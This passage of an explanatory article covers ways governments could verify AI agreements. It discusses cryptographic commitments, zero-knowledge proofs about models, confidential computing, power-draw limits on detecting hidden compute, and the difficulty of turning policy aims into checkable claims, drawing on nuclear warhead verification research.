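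Secrecy also depends on the equipment working and the warhead being aligned accurately. If the neutron source failed to start, the detector in the example would still read 2,000, and the inspector could subtract this from 5,000 to get the warhead's contribution. Small alignment errors could reveal the warhead's outline over many inspections. The panel proposed shuffling the detectors before anyone counted the bubbles, so that the inspector couldn't tell where a wrong reading came from. It concluded that the method was not exactly a zero-knowledge protocol in the cryptographers' sense, but thought the inspector's last-minute choice could be valuable in a real treaty.

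Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tried the method on real objects in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*. They arranged two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium under a hood to represent a warhead, and placed seven detectors behind the cubes with an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. They tested one valid arrangement and four fakes.

The valid arrangement gave flat readings. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube or removing one produced differences that were not plausibly due to chance. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A valid object would give a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests, so inspectors would need more bubbles or repeated measurements to be sure.

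The noise was also larger than in the ideal protocol because the team had to estimate the detectors' sensitivity and the correct preload from measurements. The owner can reduce the preload error by measuring the reference more often beforehand. Otherwise, the same error would recur at each inspection and could eventually reveal information.

Philippe and colleagues used no nuclear material and only one orientation and one neutron energy. Fast neutrons at that energy split uranium-235, which is used in bombs, about as readily as the much more common uranium-238, so a fake made of the wrong uranium might be hard to spot. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports a later experiment with slower neutrons, which can distinguish such isotopes. But no treaty uses either method, and *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge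 verification of nuclear warheads* describes the best protocol as not yet fully worked out.

### Fixing a record today and revealing it later

A government may want to reveal a secret eventually, but not yet. After an AI accident, for example, it might be willing to share its records once engineers have repaired the flaws. A rival government would then wonder whether officials had rewritten the records in the meantime.

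A cryptographic commitment solves this problem. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe it as a short string that ties its sender to a piece of data without revealing the data. A government could use one for an incident log as follows:

1. On 1 March, officials add a long random number to the log and put both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters.
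2. They give the string to the rival and keep the log and the random number secret.
3. On 1 September, they hand over the log and the number.
4. The rival puts both through the same hash function. If it gets the string it received in March, the log hasn't changed.

Changing one digit of the log would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log that produces the same string. The random number prevents others from guessing the log's contents. If the log had a single entry, with 365 possible dates, 100 types of system and 20 types of damage, there would be only 730,000 possible logs. Without the random number, an ordinary computer could try them all in seconds and find the one that matched.

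Cryptographic commitments would make a short first notice of an accident more useful. After an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, a government could send a brief notice with a commitment to the agents' records of their reasoning, then reveal part of those records months later. If it had committed to each entry separately, it could reveal the relevant ones and keep the rest secret.

The commitment shows only that the log is unchanged. Officials could have lied when they wrote it, or left an incident out. They could also hand over strings for two different logs and later open the more convenient one, so the rival should accept only one string for each period. If they refuse to open the log, the rival has reason to be suspicious but no proof.

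*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a prototype of a similar system for arms control, with which treaty partners could track each other's warheads through commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The prototype has run only in simulations so far. It combines hash functions, including a Russian standard, so that neither country has to rely on the other's cryptography. The designers of the 1963 Washington-Moscow hotline dealt with the same distrust by letting each government make its own key tapes.

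### Proofs about AI models

A developer can commit to a model by hashing its weights. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to an answer, showing that this model produced it.

A laboratory could also prove a test score this way. Suppose it commits to a model and to 500 secret questions, then proves that the model refused 480 of them. A rival government would know that the score was correct, but not whether the questions were difficult. Harack and colleagues suggest developing "meta-evaluations", which would show that a secret test measures what its owner claims. One possibility is to run the questions on a model that both sides know to be unsafe and see whether it fails.

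The main obstacle is the computing and time a proof takes, because it has to account for the enormous number of calculations behind each answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers have demonstrated such proofs for small models, but the extra computing and delay are orders of magnitude too great for commercial use of frontier models. Newer systems save some work by proving a whole answer at once instead of starting again with each new piece of text, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026). Governments might also tolerate more computing and delay than a company with millions of customers could, since they would need proofs only for a few important tests.

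*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes a long time and involves many random choices and repeated changes to the weights. In one approach, the developer proves that it carried out every update correctly on data it had committed to, and combines the proofs into a single certificate. This is easiest when training changes only a small part added to the model.

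*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes how a developer can prove that its finished weights reach a certain score on a given set of texts, without proving each training step. The auditor sees the model's architecture, the texts and the score, but not the weights. This takes less computation than proving each step because the amount doesn't grow with the length of the training. But the proof doesn't show how the developer trained the model, so it could not by itself confirm a limit on training.

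A developer could also commit to its data and weights, prove that the weights were trained on that data, and later answer auditors' questions, such as whether the data included a certain set of files on pathogens. Zero-knowledge proofs hide everything except the answers, so both governments would need to agree on which questions an auditor may ask.

### Checks on computing power

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months, which makes it easier to monitor than most software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in two. A rival must check that a country's declared computing follows the rules, and that the country isn't doing large amounts of undeclared computing.

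For declared computing, Harack and colleagues propose a system that combines commitments with a neutral data centre:

1. Equipment in the inspected country's data centre makes commitments to the code, data and weights that its chips process. This could be a security feature of the chips or a separate device on the network.
2. The rival receives the commitments, which reveal nothing by themselves.
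3. The inspected country sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitments and run tests on them, including secret tests from the rival.
5. The two countries receive only the results.

The United States could try its own dangerous questions on a Chinese model without showing China the questions or seeing the model's weights. The results could still leak information about the weights if the testing program were rigged. It might report "pass" or "fail" according to one digit of the weights instead of the model's behaviour, and so reveal a digit every time it ran. The two sides could reduce this risk by reviewing the testing program together and keeping only the questions secret.

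Confidential computing, which uses chip features to protect data during processing, could provide the commitments. It could also show directly that a developer ran a particular safety test or that a training run stayed below a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reported in April that these features did not yet work across many AI chips at once, so they could cover small tasks but not frontier training runs.

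Separate network devices avoid the need to trust the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record a fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a cluster, even if the two sides have no processor they both trust. Someone still has to check the fingerprints against the declared work. Harack and colleagues think a concentrated effort could produce suitable devices in as little as several months, but say the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown.

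Power meters would be simpler, but they are easier to fool. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured how much computing could be hidden from an auditor who monitors the power use of Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an auditor could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity from the readings. A schedule designed to use the same energy as honest work could hide at least 41%. When the auditor could also repeat the declared work under the strictest conditions, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

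If the same 5.9% applied to a data centre with 100,000 chips, a country could hide work equivalent to 5,900 of them, which is large-scale computing by Baker and colleagues' definition. Baker co-wrote both papers and had listed power sensors among the promising options in 2025, so the later result is more convincing than it would be from an opponent of the idea.

| What a rival could confirm | Mechanism | What it exposes | What it requires | Readiness |
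|---|---|---|---|---|
| A declared model gave an answer | Zero-knowledge proof | The answer | A lot of extra computing, but no inspectors | Works for small models |
| Finished weights reach a score | Zero-knowledge proof | Architecture, test texts and score | Extra computing by the developer | Research |
| A training run stayed below a limit | Confidential computing | The agreed facts about the run | Chips that both sides trust | Too limited for frontier training |
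| Declared work matches the data that chips exchanged | Network devices and a neutral data centre | Commitments and test results | Equipment on site and joint guards | Needs development |
| A declared site isn't doing much extra work | Power sensors | Power use over time | Sensors, and a way to repeat the work | Weak alone |
| A country has no secret sites | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Whatever people disclose or spies find | Access to staff or other sources | Available, but of uncertain reliability |

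### Secret sites and untrustworthy devices

Even a perfect record of one data centre reveals nothing about another that a government has kept secret. Harack and colleagues reply that intelligence agencies can look for the purchases, buildings and power supplies that a large site needs. Baker and colleagues propose adding interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers. These methods need little new technology, but staff may stay silent out of loyalty to their government or fear of it.

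Small sites are harder to find, and rules would have to exempt some of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses agreements that monitor only computing above a set threshold. It does not cover consumer graphics cards or the legal and commercial objections a government might raise. Baker and colleagues accept that a narrow military program may need too little computing to come under such rules.

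The checking devices can be compromised. A country that makes AI chips could hide a flaw in them that fakes the records, and nobody can inspect the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A network device has access to the data that a spy would want. A zero-knowledge proof can move the trade-off between transparency and security from the inspector to the equipment, but it can't remove it.

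Harack and colleagues answer that the devices used for checking can be much simpler than AI chips. The two countries could jointly make them using older manufacturing methods that are easier to inspect, then watch them continuously. They could also run two independent systems, so that a cheater would have to defeat both. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring equipment that can also shut chips down could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

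Supporters of these proposals disagree somewhat about how close they are to working. In *AI Verification*, an article for Lawfare, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing secrets. In their 2025 report, Harack and colleagues judged that rules for data centres could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that countries will be able to get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, contributed to both the Harack and Baker reports, so their agreement that the problem is solvable isn't fully independent.

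### Turning an aim into a claim

A proof can establish a fact about a file or a machine, but not what a government intends to do next. The claim must also be exact enough for a computer to check. Most statements of AI aims are too broad for that, so governments would have to replace them with narrower claims.

| Aim | Claim that a government could prove | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
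| Test models before release | "This model scored below 20% on this test." | Whether the test measures the danger |
| Limit military AI | "This model's training data contained none of these weapons files." | What other models can do |
| Keep humans in control | "An officer's key signed every strike order in this log." | Whether the officer considered the order, and whether the log is complete |

Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors can confirm that a model scored below a limit, someone still has to show that the limit makes the world safer. They treat that as a separate question. For governments, however, choosing which claim to prove may be the hardest part of the negotiation, since each will prefer a rule that its own systems already satisfy.

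The agreement that Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit would be among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues rate detailed rules for AI weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of work. A drone moves and may operate out of contact, and its owner has strong reasons to keep inspectors away. Washington and Beijing could more easily start by testing a commercial model in a data centre, although neither would learn from that who approves a strike.
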